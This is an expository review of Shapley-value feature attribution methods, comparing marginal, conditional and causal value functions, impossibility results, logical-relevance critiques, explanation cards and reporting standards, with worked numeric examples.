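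Marginal attributions for an Elastic Net model found more of the true genes than marginal attributions for Lasso, and did about as well as conditional attributions for Lasso. The conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. Scientists who train their own models may therefore not need conditional attributions, but someone who has to explain an existing model can't switch to a different one.

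The simulated response was a sum of gene activities, the form both models assume. A real drug response could involve interactions between genes or causes missing from the data, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well either ranking would work in practice.

### Matching the value function to the purpose

Watson (2021), in *Rational Shapley Values*, also argues that no value function is best in general, and adds the causal one as a third option. A purpose such as "auditing" can cover several different questions, so it helps to state the question precisely:

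| Purpose | Question | Value function | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Which inputs does the program use? | Marginal | Outputs on off-data inputs are of interest |
| Explaining a refusal | Why did this applicant score lower than accepted ones? | Marginal | Suitable references |
| Advising a change | What would happen if the applicant changed something? | Causal | Knowledge of how the features affect each other |
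| Detecting proxies | What does a protected attribute reveal about the output? | Conditional | A good estimate of the features' joint distribution |
| Discovery: prediction | Which features help predict the real outcome? | Conditional | An accurate model and a good estimate of the distribution |
| Discovery: causes | Which features affect the real outcome? | Causal, applied to the outcome | Knowledge of the causal structure |

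**Debugging.** An engineer may want to know whether a program reads a field that contains errors. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues recommend marginal attributions for this because they can distinguish between correlated features, such as weight and body mass index. Watson notes, however, that conditional attributions are a better choice if the model will only ever receive realistic inputs, since the engineer may not want to penalize it for behaving strangely on unrealistic ones.

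When the goal is to explain a refusal, the choice of references can matter more than the choice between marginal and conditional attributions. Watson trained a model on German credit data and set the approval threshold at a predicted success probability of 0.74. The average prediction was 0.70, and 189 applicants had predictions between the two. If the average is the baseline, the attributions for each of these applicants add up to a small positive number, so they explain why the applicant scored slightly above average, not why the applicant was refused. Marginal and conditional attributions have the same total, so both have this problem.

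Watson therefore compared one of these applicants, "Ruth", with successful applicants who shared her demographics. Her loan was larger than the group's average, but this slightly helped her application. Its term, about twice the group's average, counted against her.

**Advising a change.** Ruth could ask for a shorter loan, and the bank could check the effect by changing that field and rerunning the model. But if the model also uses her monthly payment, a shorter loan would change that too. Watson cites a result showing that advice that ignores causes is guaranteed to work only if the features being changed don't affect any others.

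Conditional attributions have a different problem. As Parafita and colleagues point out, conditioning on a feature also changes the distribution of the feature's causes. For example, learning that someone has a degree may change our estimate of their parents' income, but getting a degree doesn't change what their parents earned.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that even good causal advice about the model can apply only to the model's output, not the real outcome. For example, a borrower might follow the advice and get a lower predicted risk of default without becoming any more likely to repay.

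**Detecting proxies.** Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, trained a neural network to predict income from census data, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model's predictions matched the old one's for 98.5% of the data. The marginal attribution for sex fell to zero, but the conditional attributions remained similar. Both results are informative, because the model had stopped using the field directly but still made nearly the same decisions.

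Watson nevertheless prefers marginal attributions for auditing. In an approximate reconstruction of COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, the causal method gave race more credit than the marginal method did, because only the causal method counts indirect effects. Watson chose the marginal method because the audit was meant to show what the model had learned.

**Scientific discovery.** There is a mathematical reason to use conditional attributions when the goal is prediction. Let $Y$ be the real outcome, and suppose the model is as accurate as possible, so that $f(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$. Averaging over the missing features then gives

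$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = x_S]$$

The value of a coalition is therefore the best prediction of the real outcome from the kept features alone. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no features, and a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of those features. The original forest's conditional attributions, averaged over the data, closely matched the accuracy each feature added across the separate forests.

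Marginal attributions can be misleading because they include the model's behavior on inputs that don't occur in the data. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two identical features, a model that returns $x_1 - x_2$, and an outcome unrelated to either feature. The model returns 0 for every real input, but shuffling feature 1 raises the average squared error from 1 to 3, which makes the feature look important. If the features average zero, the marginal attributions at (1, 1) are 1 and −1, while the conditional ones are both zero.

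Conditional attributions can also give credit to a feature that has no relationship with the outcome. Suppose a sensor's reading $x_1$ is the amount of a chemical plus the room temperature $x_2$. The chemical and the temperature are independent, and both are standard normal. A model that predicts the amount of the chemical should return $x_1 - x_2$. For a room with an average amount of the chemical and a temperature one unit above average, the attributions are:

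| Method | Sensor reading | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | −1 |
| Conditional | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The temperature gets credit because it helps the model correct the reading. A feature like this is called a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists both marginal and conditional SHAP among the methods that credit suppressors. An engineer would want to know that the model uses the temperature, but a scientist could wrongly conclude that temperature is related to the amount of the chemical.

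Testing each feature on its own would avoid this mistake but miss features that matter only in combination. If the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two independent coin tosses is heads, the two tosses together determine it even though neither predicts it alone. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal knowledge. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) proposes asymmetric Shapley values for genetic data.

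### Objections to choosing by purpose

Rozenfeld considers every explanation of a prediction causal and therefore recommends marginal attributions regardless of context. Like the earlier criticism of conditional attributions, this argument doesn't rule out using conditional attributions to study what features indicate about an outcome, as in the LSD example.

Frye and colleagues reject marginal attributions for relying on off-data inputs. In one experiment, they used 10,000 artificial records, each with 20 features that were noisy readings of one hidden number, either 0 or 1. In 1% of the records, the first five features instead reflected the opposite number. An isolation forest, a model for detecting unusual records, identified all of these outliers. They counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if those five features had the five largest attributions. Marginal explanations were wrong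 about a quarter of the time with the least noise and two thirds of the time with the most, while conditional ones were wrong much less often.

The marginal method does badly here because it creates new outliers. Half of the references have the opposite hidden number, so replacing some of a normal record's features with theirs often produces an inconsistent record. This is a serious problem for a model meant to detect broken correlations. It matters less to an engineer who wants to know which fields a credit model uses, so the experiment doesn't justify abandoning marginal attributions altogether.

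Papers on conditional methods often treat the choice as settled. Olsen and Christensen call conditional Shapley values the standard and don't consider marginal ones, and *shapr* warns that marginal values can mislead when features are highly dependent. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, also studies conditional values but says the choice "is not a settled matter" because the two methods estimate different quantities.

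Gnasso introduces a way to compute confidence intervals for each feature's average conditional importance across the data. In a simulation with 500 records, the 95% intervals contained the true value between 91% and 96% of the time. But the simulated features were independent, which is the easiest case for a conditional method.

Chen and colleagues suggest that rewriting a model in terms of independent underlying factors might eventually make the choice unnecessary, because the marginal and conditional attributions of those factors would be equal. They leave this for future work. Readers of the explanation would also have to understand the new factors.

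### Clearer explanations and better decisions

The arguments so far concern what the attributions mean. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether people make better decisions with one kind than another. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five data sets on maternal health, credit, income and payment fraud.

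For each case, participants saw a model's risk score and the case details, usually with a bar chart of the four largest attributions and a short text explanation. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. Each participant saw different versions in random order, including some cases with no explanation.

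The researchers compared eight versions of the Shapley value and adjusted for case difficulty and participants' experience. The table shows odds ratios, where a number above 1 means better odds of a high rating or a correct decision. Clarity is relative to the average explanation, and confidence and accuracy are relative to giving no explanation.

| Replacement values | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
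|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Averages | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Marginal | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Product of marginals | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| References with chosen outputs | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

Participants gave the highest clarity rating to the product of marginals, which the study calls "joint-marginal" even though it draws every feature separately. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest that explanations true to the model may be easier to understand, but the ordinary marginal version is just as true to the model and scored only 1.18, slightly below the conditional version. The standard errors for these three versions are between 0.14 and 0.19, so the product of marginals may not be clearer than the other two.

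No version had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect. For the product of marginals, the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 1.7, which includes both a modest harm and a substantial benefit.

The conditional version raised confidence the most without improving accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could lead to automation bias, in which people rely too much on a machine's advice. Their evidence is the gap between confidence and accuracy, which doesn't directly measure how often people followed a wrong score.

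Participants may also have been reacting partly to approximation errors, which weakens the comparison between versions. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to approximate the attributions. These networks identified the same top feature as a slower reference calculation 82% of the time for the product of marginals, but only 63% of the time for the conditional version.

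Automated tests of explanation quality predicted the ratings poorly. The all-zeros baseline did best on a version of the deletion test but was rated least clear. Explanations that concentrated the credit on a few features were associated with lower confidence, even though such explanations are supposed to be easier to read.

In a study of image explanations, people also preferred a method that helped them slightly less than an older one. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) asked 43 people to guess what a picture showed from the areas an explanation highlighted. They chose the paper's new method, which highlights simple geometric shapes, as the best explanation in 60.1% of trials. Their guesses were correct 89.7% of the time with it and 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM, an older method that produces heat maps. Practitioners may choose no better, since a study that Ewald and colleagues cite found that they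 often picked methods by publication year or by whether the results matched their intuition.

For people affected by a decision, being able to challenge it may matter more than a clear explanation. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what explanations should provide under the EU's data protection law, experts found SHAP plots confusing and sometimes potentially misleading. The experts still considered the plots partly suitable for contesting a decision, because they show customers where to inquire further.

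## What an attribution does and does not tell its reader

Even an exact attribution from a suitable value function is easy to misread as the effect of a small change in the feature. Take a model with one feature, $f(x) = x(x-3)$, a baseline of 0 and an explained input of 2. The output is −2 and the baseline output is 0, so the feature's attribution is −2. The slope at 2 is $2x - 3 = 1$, so lowering $x$ slightly also lowers the output, to −2.09 at $x = 1.9$. A reader might conclude the opposite from the negative attribution.

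The attribution is correct because the output at 2 is 2 lower than the output at 0, but that comparison doesn't show how the output changes near 2. If $x$ is spread evenly from 0 to 6, the sign suggests the wrong direction for the quarter of inputs between 1.5 and 3.

Kumar and colleagues give an example with a reference distribution. The model is $2 - (x-1)^2$ and the feature is standard normal, so the average output is 0. At $x = 1$ the output is 2, so the attribution is also 2. This is the highest score the model can give, so someone who took the positive attribution as a reason to raise $x$ further would lower the score.

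### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues study attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the comparison output. They prove that if the model can be any member of a moderately rich class, such as neural networks, using attributions from any such method to infer the model's behavior near the explained input can be no better than random guessing.

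A second model, $-x$, shows why. With baseline 0 and input 2, it also has an output of −2 and an attribution of −2, but its output falls as $x$ rises. A reader who sees only these numbers has to give the same answer for both models, and it will be wrong for one of them. Using many references doesn't help, because the attribution is then $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(R)]$, and a flexible model can have almost any average output on distant references without changing near $x$.

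The theorems apply to two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, where a person wants to know which way to change a feature to get a better outcome. The other is checking whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as a hospital's label on an X-ray. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, the attribution methods also performed close to chance.

These are worst-case results, and a reader who knows more about the model can infer more. In a linear model, the attribution is $\beta_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[R_i])$, so a reader who knows whether the feature is above or below its reference average can tell the direction of its effect from the attribution's sign. A nonzero marginal attribution also means the model uses the feature for at least some inputs, because a feature that never changes the output gets zero. But a feature the model uses can also get zero, because positive and negative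 contributions can cancel.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first and then querying the model directly. In the first example, running the model at 1.9 and 2.1 answers the question about direction.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a separate limit, on rankings of correlated features. When two features are nearly interchangeable, equally accurate models can rank them in opposite orders. A ranking is faithful if it follows each model's own attributions, stable if it stays the same across these models, and complete if it always places one feature above the other. No ranking can be all three, because following each model's attributions would change the order from one model to another. An analyst who wants a stable ranking can give up completeness and report such features as tied.

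### Credit for a logically irrelevant feature

Huang and Marques-Silva raised a more radical objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They judge attributions against a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their values in the input being explained guarantees the model's output for that input, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any member makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

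This differs from the irrelevant-feature property, which concerns features that do not change the output for any input. A feature can be logically irrelevant for the input being explained and still matter for others.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example. Two features are each 0 or 1, and the explained input is (1, 1):

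| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Feature 1 is sufficient by itself, because the output is always 1 when feature 1 equals 1. It is the only minimal sufficient set, so feature 2 is irrelevant.

The example assumes that the features are independent and that every input is equally likely, so the marginal and conditional expectations are the same. The empty coalition is worth 0.75, feature 1 alone is worth 1, feature 2 alone is worth 1.25, and both together are worth 1. The attributions are therefore

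$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.75) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1.25) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.25 - 0.75) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.25$$

An attribution can give all the credit to an irrelevant feature and none to a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for boolean functions with any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can get more credit than a relevant one. Létoffé and colleagues extend the examples to continuous models and argue that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of the many studies that rely on SHAP.

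Comparing the explained input with one reference at a time shows where these numbers come from:

| Reference | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0.25 |

Feature 1 affects the output in two of the comparisons, but the effects cancel. Feature 2 gets all its credit from the comparison with (0, 0), because raising it while feature 1 is still 0 raises the output by 2. Feature 2 therefore helps explain why the output is 1 rather than −0.5, even though changing it now would not affect the output.

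Defenders of attributions can reply that the Shapley value and the logical definition serve different purposes. The Shapley value divides the difference from the references, while the logical definition identifies what guarantees the output. The counterexamples don't show that the division is wrong, but they do show that users shouldn't read zero as "unimportant for this prediction". That mistake is understandable, since Štrumbelj and Kononenko themselves treated zero as meaning that a feature made no contribution in their 2010 paper.

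### A value function based on sufficiency

The critics don't reject the Shapley value itself, only the usual value functions. They proposed a replacement in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), and Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, turned it into a practical method:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

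In the example, feature 1 now has an attribution of 1 and feature 2 has 0. In general, a feature's attribution is the probability that it makes the set sufficient when features are added in random order, much as a voter can turn a losing coalition into a winning one.

Irrelevant features always get zero attribution, because adding one never makes an insufficient set sufficient. If adding feature $i$ to an insufficient set $S$ makes it sufficient, the larger set contains a minimal sufficient set. That minimal set must include $i$, since otherwise $S$ would already have been sufficient, so $i$ is relevant.

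This repair discards information about the size of effects. If the output at (0, 0) were −1,000 instead of −0.5, the new attributions would not change. When outputs are continuous, the user must also choose a tolerance, which is how much the output may change and still count as the same. In the example, a tolerance below 0.5 gives attributions of 1 and 0. With a tolerance of exactly 0.5, outputs of 1 and 1.5 count as the same, so feature 2 is sufficient too and each feature gets 1/2.

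Checking every possible input is usually impractical, so Marques-Silva and colleagues check only a sample. A set of features counts as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the explained input on those features has the same output. Sampling is fast, but as with conditional expectations, exact matching gives every feature equal credit when the explained input's values are unique. The method therefore lets users define when two values are similar enough to match.

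The researchers compared the top five features from their tool, nuSHAP, with those from SHAP on 11 data sets. They report essentially no correlation, but their figures are more mixed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0 for handwritten digits, between 0.3 and 0.4 for the Adult census data, and 0.84 for the iris flower data. The iris data have only four features, so some overlap is unavoidable. The disagreement can't show that SHAP is wrong, because the two tools measure different quantities.

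### Additive shares and what people want from explanations

The second half of *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* asks whether people want explanations in the form of shares at all. One difficulty is that shares hide interactions. Compare these two models, where the features are independent and average zero:

| Model | Output at (1, 1) | Attributions | Output at (0, 1) |
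|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| $2x_1x_2$ | 2 | 1, 1 | 0 |

The two models have identical attributions, but setting feature 1 to zero removes half the output in the first model and all of it in the second. More generally, if a model multiplies $n$ independent features that average zero, any coalition with a missing feature has value zero, so every feature gets an attribution of $f(x)/n$. For the model $x_1x_2$ at (10, 0.2), each feature gets 1, although one input is fifty times the other.

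Kumar and colleagues trace this to the additivity axiom. Without it, one could divide the total equally among all features that make any difference. That would explain a linear model poorly, but the Shapley value divides the total this way for products like these. Reporting a separate number for each interaction would distinguish the two models in the table, but a model with 20 features has 190 pairs, not counting larger groups.

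Like Merrick and Taly, they note that people explain events by contrast, and they add that people choose a few causes instead of dividing credit among all of them. In an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has either of two mutations. People tend to name the temperature as the cause, because long wings never occur without it, whereas either mutation could have replaced the other. Baseline Shapley divides the credit equally between the temperature and the mutation when a beetle with the right temperature and one mutation is compared with a beetle that has neither.

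A better reference can fix part of this. If the comparison beetle has the same mutation but lived at another temperature, the entire attribution goes to temperature. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that Merrick and Taly's approach allows such contrasts, but object that each attribution still averages several different contrasts. Suppose a bank accepts only applicants with both a high income and high savings, and we compare an applicant who has neither with one who has both. Each feature gets an attribution of −1/2, but raising either one alone would still leave the applicant rejected.

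Kumar and colleagues consider three reasons for wanting an explanation: to show respect for the person affected, to help them get a different result, and to check whether the model's rules are acceptable. They conclude that Shapley values don't naturally serve any of these purposes. For checking a model, they suggest asking more specific questions, such as whether it would be more accurate without a certain feature. Attributions can suggest which features to examine, but answering such a question requires a direct test.

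### Explanation cards

A more recent proposal keeps the attributions and adds information about what a reader can conclude from them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, by Günther and colleagues, describes a doctor whose software predicts heart disease. For a 43-year-old patient, age has an attribution of −0.22. The doctor might assume that similar patients have similar attributions. If a plot shows attributions for age rising from 43 to 53, the doctor might also assume that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, or that risk rises with age in general.

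All three assumptions can fail. Suppose the model is $f = x_1 + x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ is age relative to the average and $x_2$ is an independent feature that also averages zero. The marginal attributions are

$$\phi_1 = x_1 + \frac{x_1x_2}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{x_1x_2}{2}$$

For patients with $x_2 = -1.5$, the attribution for age is $0.25x_1$, which rises with age. But the prediction, $-0.5x_1$, falls with age because the other feature's attribution falls by 0.75 for each unit of age. A plot of age attributions alone wouldn't show that the prediction falls.

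The problem disappears if the model is additive, since each attribution then depends only on its own feature. Günther and colleagues prove an approximate version for a region around the explained input. Let $X$ be a random input from this region, and suppose that for every feature $j$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \mathrm{Var}\left( \phi_j(X) \mid X_j \right) \right] \leq \varepsilon$$

This means that once a feature's own value is known, its attribution varies little. Replacing each attribution with its average given the feature's own value then produces an additive model that matches $f$ in the region with a mean squared error of at most $n^2\varepsilon$. The model's error is the sum of $n$ differences, each between an attribution and its average. The square of this sum is at most $n$ times the sum of the squares, and each square averages at most $\varepsilon$.

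The guarantee weakens quickly as features are added. With ten features and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the typical error could be as large as 0.1, which is a lot for a predicted probability. The actual error may be much smaller, and the provider can measure it.

They also show that attributions do carry information about the model's behavior if all of them stay within small tolerances across the region. In that case, the output can differ from the patient's by at most the sum of the tolerances.

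The card for the doctor covers a region around the patient's 50 nearest neighbors in the data. For each feature, it plots these patients' attributions with a fitted curve. It also shows the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when the software varies that feature for each patient and keeps the others fixed. The doctor can use the curve as a rough guide to the feature's effect if this range is narrow, but the card includes a warning against doing so if the range is wide.

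The most useful part of the card is therefore the direct test that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running on the model. But this test can also create inputs unlike the data, and its result describes the model, not the patient's health.

Günther and colleagues suggest that such cards could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The act requires providers of high-risk systems to give the organizations that use them enough information to interpret the output. This requirement applies to stand-alone systems from December 2027. The technical standards that will guide compliance are still being written.

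### What a usable report must name

Explanation cards describe what a reader can conclude, but readers also need to know how the analyst computed the numbers. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace such disagreements to choices that authors often leave unstated, including the value function and the reference.

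In *We need to explain our explanations*, Pliatsika proposes a "Shapley Card" that lists these choices and the purpose of the explanation. One example uses artificial data about survival show auditions, where the possible results are "no", "maybe" and "yes". A woman with medium muscle mass and below-average height gets a "no". With all contestants as references, muscle mass has the largest attribution. But her agent wants to know why she didn't get a "maybe". When Pliatsika explained the "maybe" result using only "maybe" contestants as references, muscle mass got no credit and gender got the most. This matches the rules used to generate the data, under which a man with the same muscle mass would have got a "maybe" at any height.

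Requiring everyone to use the same settings would make reports shorter and easier to compare. Pliatsika objects that every reader would then get an answer to the same question. The agent, for example, would still learn about muscle mass even when the obstacle was gender.

The scale of the output is easy to overlook. An attribution of 2 in log-odds can correspond to a rise in probability from 1% to 7% or from 50% to 88%, depending on the starting point. The table shows what a report could state for the Lending Club borrower whom Merrick and Taly compared with accepted applicants:

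| Item | Entry for the borrower |
|---|---|
| Output and scale | Predicted probability of default, 0.28 |
| Value function | Marginal expectation, with all replacement values from the same record |
| References | Accepted applicants, with an average predicted risk of 0.05 |
| Features | The model's five inputs, each treated separately |
| Sampling error | Less than ±0.001 for each attribution (95% interval) |
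| Largest attribution | Recently opened accounts, 0.11 |

With this information, a reader can say that recently opened accounts make up 0.11 of the 0.23 difference between the borrower's predicted risk and the accepted applicants' average. It doesn't follow that the predicted risk would have been 0.11 lower if the borrower had opened fewer accounts. To find that out, the bank would have to change the number of accounts and run the model again.
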